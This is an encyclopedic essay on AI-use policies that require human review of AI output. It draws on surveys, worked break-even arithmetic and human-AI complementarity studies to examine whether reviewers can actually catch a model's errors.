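# AI-use policies that assume human reviewers can out-reason the system

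## What review clauses ask of people

Companies, hospitals and governments permit many uses of artificial intelligence only if a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. A provision that sets this condition is called a review clause. A typical one would read, "A qualified person must review the output before use." Review clauses appear in statutes, professional guidelines, suppliers' terms and staff handbooks. Some require a person to check or approve every output, while others require only that a person be able to overrule one.

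Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, has a fuller review clause. It covers recommendations about a particular person's medical treatment, credit, housing, employment or public benefits, among other matters. A qualified reviewer must "meaningfully review" each recommendation, with authority to change it, before it reaches that person or takes effect. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result.

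Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. A review clause protects the patient only if the reviewer can recognise that the dose is wrong, has time to check it, has the relevant facts, such as the patient's weight and kidney function, and has the authority to refuse it. The reviewer must also form their own judgement rather than sign off on whatever the model recommends.

### The conditions for useful review

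Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and reach a similar list. The overseer needs causal power, meaning some action that would avert the harm. A broken stop button does not count, nor does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The overseer also needs "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge, though not perfect knowledge, to see that a risk is imminent and what would avert it. The other two conditions are self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to prevent the harm.

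Real schemes have failed on most of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, collected cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Poland, from 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but management set volume targets and many employees passed the notices on without proper review. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked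 the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

Several causes are mixed together in the Watson case, and it matters which one was at work because an employer can choose to fix some of them by giving reviewers time and authority. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks whether operators can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal, whether they have a maximum workload for each shift, and whether other tasks compete with the reviewing.

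The EDPS asks for an up-to-date "competency matrix", a record of the skills that each role needs. Such a record can establish that a reviewer is a good radiologist, but not that they can tell a particular model's wrong readings from its right ones. A clause that requires only "a qualified person" rests on the unstated premise that the reviewer can do this, which is the capability assumption. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats successful error detection as dependent on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's capability and the interventions available. A reviewer's ability to catch errors is therefore relative to the mistakes a given model makes, and it can change as soon as the supplier releases a new model.

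The remaining condition is deference, which psychologists studied in cockpits and hospitals long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the system's wrong advice, sometimes despite visible evidence against it.

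### In the loop and on the loop

Policies often describe the reviewer as either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. A human in the loop must act on each case before the output takes effect, while a human on the loop can step in while monitoring a system that acts by itself. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. They place the border between the two at levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, and at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. A distracted reviewer therefore holds everything up at level five but lets everything through at level six.

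One person can hold both positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. In either position, a reviewer may override the system, which means departing from its recommendation.

Requiring a mandatory sign-off or a "human in the loop" does not establish whether the reviewer is competent. A mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if that person signs mechanically, and Baum and Laux do not count such rubber-stamping as oversight. The phrase "human in the loop" is also vague about the person's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential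 acts, and in machine learning the human gives feedback that the model can learn from. Only some of these jobs require the person to know better than the machine, since an officer can supply the authority for a strike without being good at aiming.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined what official documents demand. Green searched for recently passed or proposed laws on AI and privacy, followed leads in academic writing and the news, and gathered documents from the vendors and managers of two controversial types of risk-assessment tool. One type predicts reoffending and similar outcomes for criminal courts, and the other, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether a child will be placed in care within two years. Green kept only the 41 documents that discuss human use or oversight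 of algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about the two types of tool.

Green then coded the documents inductively, drawing the categories from the text instead of setting them beforehand. In each document, Green looked for the central principle of human oversight and any mechanism meant to implement it, and found three approaches overall. The counts describe this collection, not policies worldwide, because Green chose the risk tools, which make up a quarter of the sample, for their notoriety.

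Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the model for many of the others, which come from countries as far apart as Kenya and Brazil. Twelve of the laws grant a right to human intervention after the fact. Green points out that almost any nominal human involvement exempts a decision from such a restriction, and that the right to intervention leaves it to the harmed person to complain.

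Fourteen documents stress human discretion: one law, three pieces of guidance and the ten papers on risk tools. They rely most heavily on the assumption that reviewers can out-reason the system, because they present discretion as the answer to admitted flaws in the tool. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS reoffending score, acknowledged that the algorithm makes mistakes and advised that staff "override the computed risk as appropriate". Allegheny County defended its tool by saying that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions", but neither statement is evidence that staff override the right cases.

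The last seven, two laws or bills and five pieces of guidance, require human input to be "meaningful". Their drafters had noticed that a person can be present and useless. Green finds three components in what they ask for:

1. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, which takes both competence and authority.
2. The reviewer must understand how the algorithm operates and reaches its outputs.
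3. The reviewer must not depend on the algorithm, and must weigh all the information relevant to the decision.

None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely or gives inspectors a standard for telling a meaningful review from a token one. The first component lists competence as a quality the reviewer should have, but Green found no policy that required anyone to test people and algorithm together before deployment. Green instead proposes "institutional oversight", in which agencies would have to justify both the algorithm and its human oversight with evidence, and win public approval, before using them.

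As a rough indicator, some of the guidance counts a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This is sensible enough for a poor tool. But if a model is right in 99 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99 times and, by this indicator, appear to be rubber-stamping. A worse reviewer who overrode ten correct outputs would appear more conscientious.

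Green published the survey in 2022, and its two newest documents, Canada's directive on automated decisions and the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, are from 2021. General-purpose language models were not yet in wide official use. The tools that prompted these policies mostly produced a score, a category or a facial match.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) explain why review was more workable when AI tools were narrow. In policing, they write, a narrow tool performs one task with a known error rate, and the officer adds context that the tool lacks, weighs its known weaknesses and takes responsibility for the decision. The officer is not expected to redo the calculation. A general-purpose model that summarises a case file or drafts an intelligence assessment is doing the officer's own analytical work, and the reviewer must judge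 all of it. Policies now demand "meaningful" review of general-purpose models in largely the same words they used for narrow tools.

### A test for the capability assumption

A reader can test how far a clause relies on the reviewer having better judgement than the model by assuming the reviewer is less accurate at the task and checking what protection the clause still gives. This test does not require knowing how good any actual reviewer is.

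A review clause might require a qualified person to check a treatment recommendation. If the doctor is less accurate than the model, the model is right more often in cases where only one of them is right, so a doctor who overrules it in every disagreement makes the decisions worse on average. A doctor who always defers to the model adds nothing to their accuracy. To improve the decisions, the doctor would have to identify the disagreements in which the model is wrong, and the assumption that the doctor is less accurate gives no reason to expect that skill. The clause would then be a much weaker safeguard against wrong treatment.

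Human review can still help when the reviewer is worse than the model overall. The reviewer may recognise one type of mistake that models make and clinicians do not. The doctor may know something that never reached the model, for instance that the patient stopped taking the tablets a month ago. Review also gives the patient a named, licensed person to hold to account. These benefits come from information and accountability rather than from better reasoning, and whoever drafts the clause could ask for them directly.

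For some decisions, the direction of the reviewer's mistakes also matters. Anthropic exempts certain wholly favourable outcomes, such as paying an insurance claim, so that people review refusals and reductions. A weak reviewer who wrongly overturns a refusal costs the insurer money but doesn't harm the claimant. Such a clause can therefore protect the individual even while it makes decisions less accurate.

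Where a model controls equipment that could injure someone, another clause of the same policy requires that a qualified individual be able to "observe the equipment's operation and stop it at any time". This still protects people if the model is better than that individual at the task, say at steering a robot arm through a crowded workshop. A person who could never plan the arm's path can still see that it is about to hit a colleague, and an unnecessary stop delays production by a few minutes. The policy also requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, to enforce limits on things like speed and force, which needs no human judgement in the moment.

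The power to stop a system works only under three conditions, though. The danger must be visible to someone who knows less than the model. Anthropic's list of covered equipment includes industrial processes whose faults cause indirect harm, such as food poisoning, and an observer on the factory floor may see nothing wrong while a batch goes bad. There must also be a safe state to stop in, which is easier to arrange for a conveyor belt than for a device delivering a drug to a patient. And the person must have time to act. Baum and Laux note that a car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so a human can influence it only beforehand, by setting the thresholds that trigger it. Where these conditions fail, a stop clause begins to depend on the observer's foresight, and so relies on the capability assumption again.

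### Inattention and inability

A reviewer may miss an error because they didn't look hard enough, or because they couldn't recognize it even after looking carefully. The mistake is approved either way, but the capability assumption fails only in the second case.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that isolates inattention fairly well. Participants made prescribing decisions with and without software that issues safety alerts. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to give a necessary alert, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than in a control condition with no software. Most of those errors were serious, and some were potentially lethal. The software was simple, and participants were able to catch errors of this kind without it, but they overlooked them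 while it was running. Advanced models can produce the same bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when they used a language model, even when the model was wrong.

People who monitor a system from on the loop are especially prone to inattention. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, employed to watch the road, had a television show playing on her phone. Sterz and colleagues argue that if overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the arrangement itself is ineffective, so not all such cases can be blamed on individual vice. The remedies are largely up to the employer, and the EDPS lists several: rotating operators between tasks,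 limiting their workload and planting simulated anomalies to keep them alert.

None of these helps a reviewer who cannot recognise the error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which both the EDPS and Green draw on. Engineers install an automatic system because it "can do the job better than the operator", and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and thought the operator could at best judge whether the computer's decisions were broadly acceptable. Green argues that agencies do the same with predictive algorithms, adopting them because they predict more accurately than staff and then assigning the same staff to quality control.

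Relins and Birks describe a dilemma in reviewing the output of general-purpose models. To find an error in a model's analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently. A reviewer who already knows it did not need the model, and one who derives it has done the work that the model was supposed to save.

Stated this generally, the dilemma is too strong, because checking work is sometimes far easier than producing it. A clerk can look up whether a cited judgment exists without being able to write the brief that cites it. The argument is much stronger for summaries and assessments, which police forces want these models to produce. The fault in a summary or assessment may be an omission that only someone who has read the whole file would notice.

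Reviewers become less able to catch mistakes as models improve. The mistakes that a competent professional would spot at a glance are likely to disappear early, so more of those that remain are ones few reviewers can see. Better models also make it harder for reviewers to stay attentive. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that each satisfactory interaction can raise people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures are too rare to correct it. The paper offers this as a conceptual account, not a measurement, but it fits the prescribing result.

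So the two failures will often occur together, and an organisation needs an experiment to tell which it has. The EDPS's checklist recommends planting anomalies and periodically testing operators without the system's support, which could form the basis of one. A reviewer who misses a planted error during routine work, but finds it when told the file contains one, was not paying attention. If the reviewer still cannot find it after being warned and given a free afternoon to look, more training in vigilance will not help.

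## When a human check makes results better or worse

A reviewer corrects some of a model's wrong outputs and makes some of its right ones wrong. Policies that require review are written with the corrections in mind, but when a model is accurate, the reviewer has many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. Whether review improves results overall depends on three numbers an organisation could measure: the model's accuracy, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and the share of right outputs the reviewer makes wrong.

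### The break-even accuracy

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false-correction rate, *f*, is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. The answers that are right after review are the model's right answers that the reviewer left alone, plus the wrong ones that the reviewer fixed:

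accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil, which means that (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *af*. Solving for *a* gives the condition for review to help:

*a* < *c* / (*c* + *f*)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's errors but also changes one in twenty of its right answers to wrong ones. The review then improves accuracy only if the model is less than about 91 per cent accurate (0.5/0.55). If the model is 80 per cent accurate, 1,000 cases contain 200 errors. The reviewer fixes 100 of them and spoils 40 of the 800 right answers, so accuracy rises to 86 per cent. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, the same reviewer fixes 25 errors but spoils an average of 47.5 right answers, so accuracy falls to 92.75 per cent.

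| Model alone | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Break-even | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 5% | 91% | 86% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 91% | 92.75% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 20% | 5% | 80% | 91.25% |

In the lower half of the table, the errors are subtler and the reviewer catches only a fifth of them. The break-even accuracy drops to 80 per cent, and checking the weaker model leaves its accuracy unchanged, because the reviewer fixes 40 answers and spoils 40. If a model is 99 per cent accurate, even a reviewer who catches half of the errors must spoil no more than about one right answer in 200 to avoid making results worse.

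Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't get around the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for language models that revise their own answers. It builds on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which split self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. If the rates stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy towards *c*/(*c* + *f*), in the notation above, wherever it started. Eight models followed the predicted curve closely over five rounds.

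If human reviewers behaved the same way, a second check would raise the 80 per cent model's accuracy from 86 to 88.7 per cent and lower the 95 per cent model's from 92.75 to 91.7. Further checks would bring both closer to 91. People's rates are unlikely to stay constant, though, because a third signatory who knows that two colleagues have approved a document probably checks it less carefully.

### The rates in seven clinical datasets

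In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this condition that needs only a count of overrides. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person and that the person never abandons an answer the two agree on. The pair is then more accurate than the AI alone if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right.

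They also tabulate seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The counts can be used to calculate how many of the AI's errors the clinicians caught and how many of its right answers they changed to wrong ones. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions caught about 42 per cent of the errors and changed about 5.5 per cent of the right answers, which raised accuracy from the AI's 73 per cent to 80 per cent. Radiologists reading knee scans caught about 66 per cent of the errors but changed about 20 per cent of the right answers. Accuracy fell from the AI's 80 per cent to 77 per cent despite the higher catch rate, so a hospital can't judge a human check by that rate alone.

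In all four datasets where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts point at least as much to clinicians overruling the AI too freely, since in those four datasets they wrongly rejected between 10 and 20 per cent of its right answers. Seven datasets, five of them with a simulated AI, are not enough to settle the cause. Still, the 5 per cent false-correction rate in the worked example seems optimistic, since it is about the lowest in the seven datasets.

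### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a pharmacist who lets a wrong prescription through may poison someone, while wrongly holding back a correct one may delay it by an hour. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, review is worthwhile while 10(1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. For the reviewer who catches half of the errors, review then stays worthwhile until the system's accuracy reaches about 99 per cent, up from 91.

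For the 95 per cent model, this reviewer increases the number of wrong outcomes per 1,000 cases from 50 to about 72. But if each spoiled right answer counts as one unit of harm and each missed error as ten, total harm falls from 500 units to just under 300. Review can therefore be worthwhile against rare, severe harms even when it makes decisions less accurate overall. This defence depends on knowing which mistake does more harm. Where the reviewer might wrongly cancel an ambulance, spoiling a right answer could be worse than missing an error. If it is ten times as harmful, the same reviewer is worth having only when the model is less than 50 per cent accurate.

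The reviewer's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Reviewing an entry pays only if its chance of being right is below 1 minus the error rate that remains after review, minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs £2 and leaves one entry in a hundred wrong. If an error costs £200, it pays to check any entry that is less than 98 per cent likely to be right. If an error costs £20, the threshold drops to 89 per cent. Using one confidence threshold for a whole document is therefore wasteful, because a wrong account number and a wrong letterhead don't do the same damage. The rule is a simplification, since reviewers differ in skill and add errors of their own.

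### Discernment and readiness to overrule

Both *c* and *f* depend partly on how suspicious a reviewer is. A more suspicious reviewer will catch more errors but also spoil more right answers. Signal detection theory separates two things: how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case, and how much suspicion they need before they act. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to score tests in which candidates check an AI's work. The best level of suspicion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

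The capability assumption is about how well reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Their readiness to overrule the model is more like a habit, which an employer can change. Textbook versions of the theory assume that reviewers' suspicion of right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the earlier reviewer, who catches half of the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the right answers, would do best to overrule a model that is right 95 per cent of the time only when very sure. They would then catch about 17 per cent of the errors, spoil less than half a per cent of the right answers and raise accuracy to about 95.4 per cent.

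A reviewer who can tell when their own judgement is reliable need not make results worse. But this reviewer would overrule only about one output in 80, and the gain is under half a percentage point.

People don't always follow the advice of a more accurate model, even when they know how accurate it is. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants advised by a model that was 90 per cent accurate scored 76 per cent, even though they were shown its accuracy and confidence. They would have scored about 89 per cent if they had always followed its advice. Participants with a weak model scored 57 per cent, which was not significantly better than the model alone.

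A better model can also reduce reviewers' catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking very accurate output can become more expensive as errors become rarer. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. An organisation that upgrades its model but relies on last year's catch rate is therefore likely to overrate its reviewers, because break-even may have fallen while the model's accuracy rose.

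### How a less accurate reviewer can still help

The break-even condition doesn't include the reviewer's own accuracy at the task, so a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve its results in three main ways.

Checking work can be easier than doing it, as when a clerk looks up a cited judgment, but only for faults that such a check can reveal. Anyone can confirm that a hospital rota never puts a nurse on two shifts at once, but judging whether a fairer rota was possible is about as hard as finding one. The same is true of judging whether a treatment plan is the best available.

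In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed lay people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving the reader of a long text one specific hypothesis to test, but on tedious questions people accepted wrong suggestions to save effort. On the questions where the model was least confident, accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, mostly because people adopted the model's right answers. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

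A reviewer may also make different mistakes from the model. Their errors are independent if knowing that one is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is. Suppose a model is 95 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions, a reviewer is 80 per cent accurate, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 50 mistakes, and the reviewer has the right answer to 40 of them. A reviewer who got all the same questions wrong as the model, plus some others, could not correct any of its mistakes.

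Independence makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it. In the same 1,000 cases, the reviewer disagrees with the model 40 times when the reviewer is right and 190 times when the model is right. Always choosing the right answer when they disagree would give 99 per cent accuracy, but always choosing the reviewer's answer would give 80 per cent. To improve on the model's accuracy, the reviewer must be able to pick out the 40 cases from the 190.

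Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human judgement could improve on a model's. They collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or its answer deceptive, and took the most common answer of three raters. That answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of the questions the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always chose the correct answer when the two disagreed would have scored 78 per cent. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60).

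Shi and colleagues could not turn this into better decisions. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-model pairing, even the best rule in each for choosing between the two answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better source alone. Xu and colleagues also found little benefit, with a wider gap in skill. GPT-5-mini outscored their participants by 19 points, and the people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Combining the two added 0.4 points, too little for the study to distinguish from chance.

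Showing people the model's work may also reduce the independence that made them useful. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points, so their overall score hardly changed, and a manager looking only at that score would have missed the drop. These comparisons between conditions don't prove cause, and the raters were not specialists. Shi and colleagues also chose questions that are hard for models, which leaves more room for human corrections than routine work would.

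Agreement between a reviewer and an AI can also mislead when their errors are not independent. If a doctor and a model rely on the same faulty blood test, their agreement adds little evidence, but the doctor may feel more certain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people who treat overlapping signals as separate can make worse decisions with an AI's help than without it.

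Finally, the reviewer may have information that the model lacks, such as a doctor who knows that a patient has stopped taking their tablets. Such a reviewer may catch few errors, because most errors have other causes. But if they overrule the model only when they hold a decisive fact, they will almost never spoil a right answer. A reviewer who catches one error in ten and spoils one right answer in a thousand has a break-even accuracy of 99 per cent, higher than that of the reviewer who catches half of the errors.

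People risk treating too many cases as exceptions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes earlier work that urges designers to name the specific source of any expected benefit, such as different information or objectives, instead of assuming that a person will help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to measure how much usable information each party has that the other has not used.

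### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on earlier systems. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what many review clauses require.

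On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was small, with a Hedges' *g* (the difference between two average scores, in standard deviations) of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64. Both results can hold because the AI alone often did better than the people alone, and its advice improved their performance without bringing it up to the AI's level.

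The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both effects using the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. For every hundred AI answers, people introduced four more errors than they corrected on the hotel reviews, and corrected 17 more than they introduced on the bird pictures.

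Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the split occurs because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Malone calls this only probable in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, and the experiments did not test it directly. Part of the split arises because a more accurate AI makes fewer errors for reviewers to catch and gives more right answers that they might wrongly change.

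These results are now dated. Most of the systems were classifiers, and about 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options. The few tasks that involved creating something showed a gain, but it was not statistically significant. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. Comparing the human-AI combination with the better of two measured scores also puts it at a slight disadvantage, because chance sometimes inflates the higher score.

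### Feedback and learning

Another criticism is that the participants had little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) examined how the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis treated their participants. A typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

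The studies with feedback had somewhat better results (estimated *g* = 0.12) than those without (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger where the AI explained its answers, with estimates of 0.3 with feedback and −0.31 without. This may be because an explanation makes any answer more persuasive, and people learn which explanations to distrust only by finding out which answers were wrong.

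This evidence is tentative because only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval around the 0.3 runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals. That would raise accuracy partly by reducing false corrections, but it doesn't show that people became better at finding the AI's errors.

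Even so, the criticism matters for review clauses, because many reviewers work under the same conditions as participants in the pessimistic studies. An official who approves a refusal of benefits may never hear whether it was right, and a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. Berger and colleagues caution that people learn little from late or noisy feedback, but an employer could give its reviewers prompt feedback on cases where it already knows the answer.

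### Experiments with generative AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same three researchers' meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Without the most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

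The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experimenters recorded how the AI performed alone. Without that record, a study can show that AI helps people but can't test a review clause's assumption that people help the AI. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its models are older than those in use today. The authors' checks on their agents' work were also small. The 2024 split suggests that losses will grow as models pull further ahead of the people checking them.

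Better results were associated with having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, instead of having one judge the other's complete answer. With the work divided, the combination came closer to outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone, or did outperform them. The earlier meta-analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, and their average gain was too uncertain to show a benefit. The newer association is also exploratory, and the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. It does fit the arithmetic, since a person who supplies a missing fact or makes one part of the decision has fewer chances to spoil the parts that the model gets right.

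## Rules that staff must verify AI output before using it

The review clause that office workers are most likely to meet tells them to check AI output before relying on it. The judiciary of England and Wales wrote in its 2023 guidance for judges that information from an AI tool "must be checked before it is used or relied upon". Since 2025, California's court rules have required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy under which judges and staff take reasonable steps to verify the material and correct its errors. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat AI output as "unvetted source material". That instruction is practical because reporters already know to confirm a stranger's tip with someone else.

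The English guidance came unusually close to stating the assumption that reviewers can out-reason the system. It described AI tools as useful for finding material that a judge would recognise as correct, but poor for researching anything new that the judge could not verify. A rule that only tells staff to check the output allows both uses.

Organisations often report their compliance with these rules in only a few words. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and its *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework that helps examiners assess how banks use AI. In a footnote, the OCC says it prepared the framework with AI's help and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. A bank reading this can't tell whether that person compared each of the framework's 16 components with existing law or read the document once for style.

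### What AI developers ask of their customers

Suppliers make customers responsible for checking AI output. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output for accuracy, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The matching clause in OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also makes the customer solely responsible but doesn't mention human review. Both clauses allocate liability whether or not the customer's staff can find errors, and they give very little protection to the people affected by the output.

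OpenAI sets stricter conditions for some uses. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* prohibits "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", including in education, housing and employment. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes terms of use that rule out tailored legal or medical advice for individual users "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine is not their lawyer or doctor. That is fair, but someone who consults a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer is poorly equipped to evaluate its answer.

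Anthropic requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations, which does more for the person affected than a rule that doesn't specify who must review them. An earlier Anthropic policy asked for a "qualified professional in that field" to review any content before a business gave it to consumers. Both versions also require the business to disclose that it used AI.

The current clause has a gap, though, because Anthropic exempts internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis that are not themselves the recommendation delivered. Suppose a benefits office has Claude summarise a claimant's file, and an official then reviews a recommendation that relies on the summary. The policy requires a meaningful review of the recommendation, but nobody has a separate duty to check the summary. If the summary leaves out a medical letter, the official may still find the recommendation reasonable.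 Relins and Birks describe the same problem in policing, where a summary of an incident seems clerical until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. They conclude that the stakes depend on where an output goes within an organisation, which the person who requests it may not know.

### Lawyers' duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. Some judges have added their own requirements. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-drafted text against printed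 law reports or a traditional legal database. Unlike most of the clauses above, Starr's order specifies what the lawyer must compare the text with.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies the profession's model ethics rules to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. How much review is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, the lawyer must correct false statements of law and fact, misleading arguments, and any failure to include controlling authority (precedent the court must follow). The opinion is advisory, and state regulators and courts enforce their own rules.

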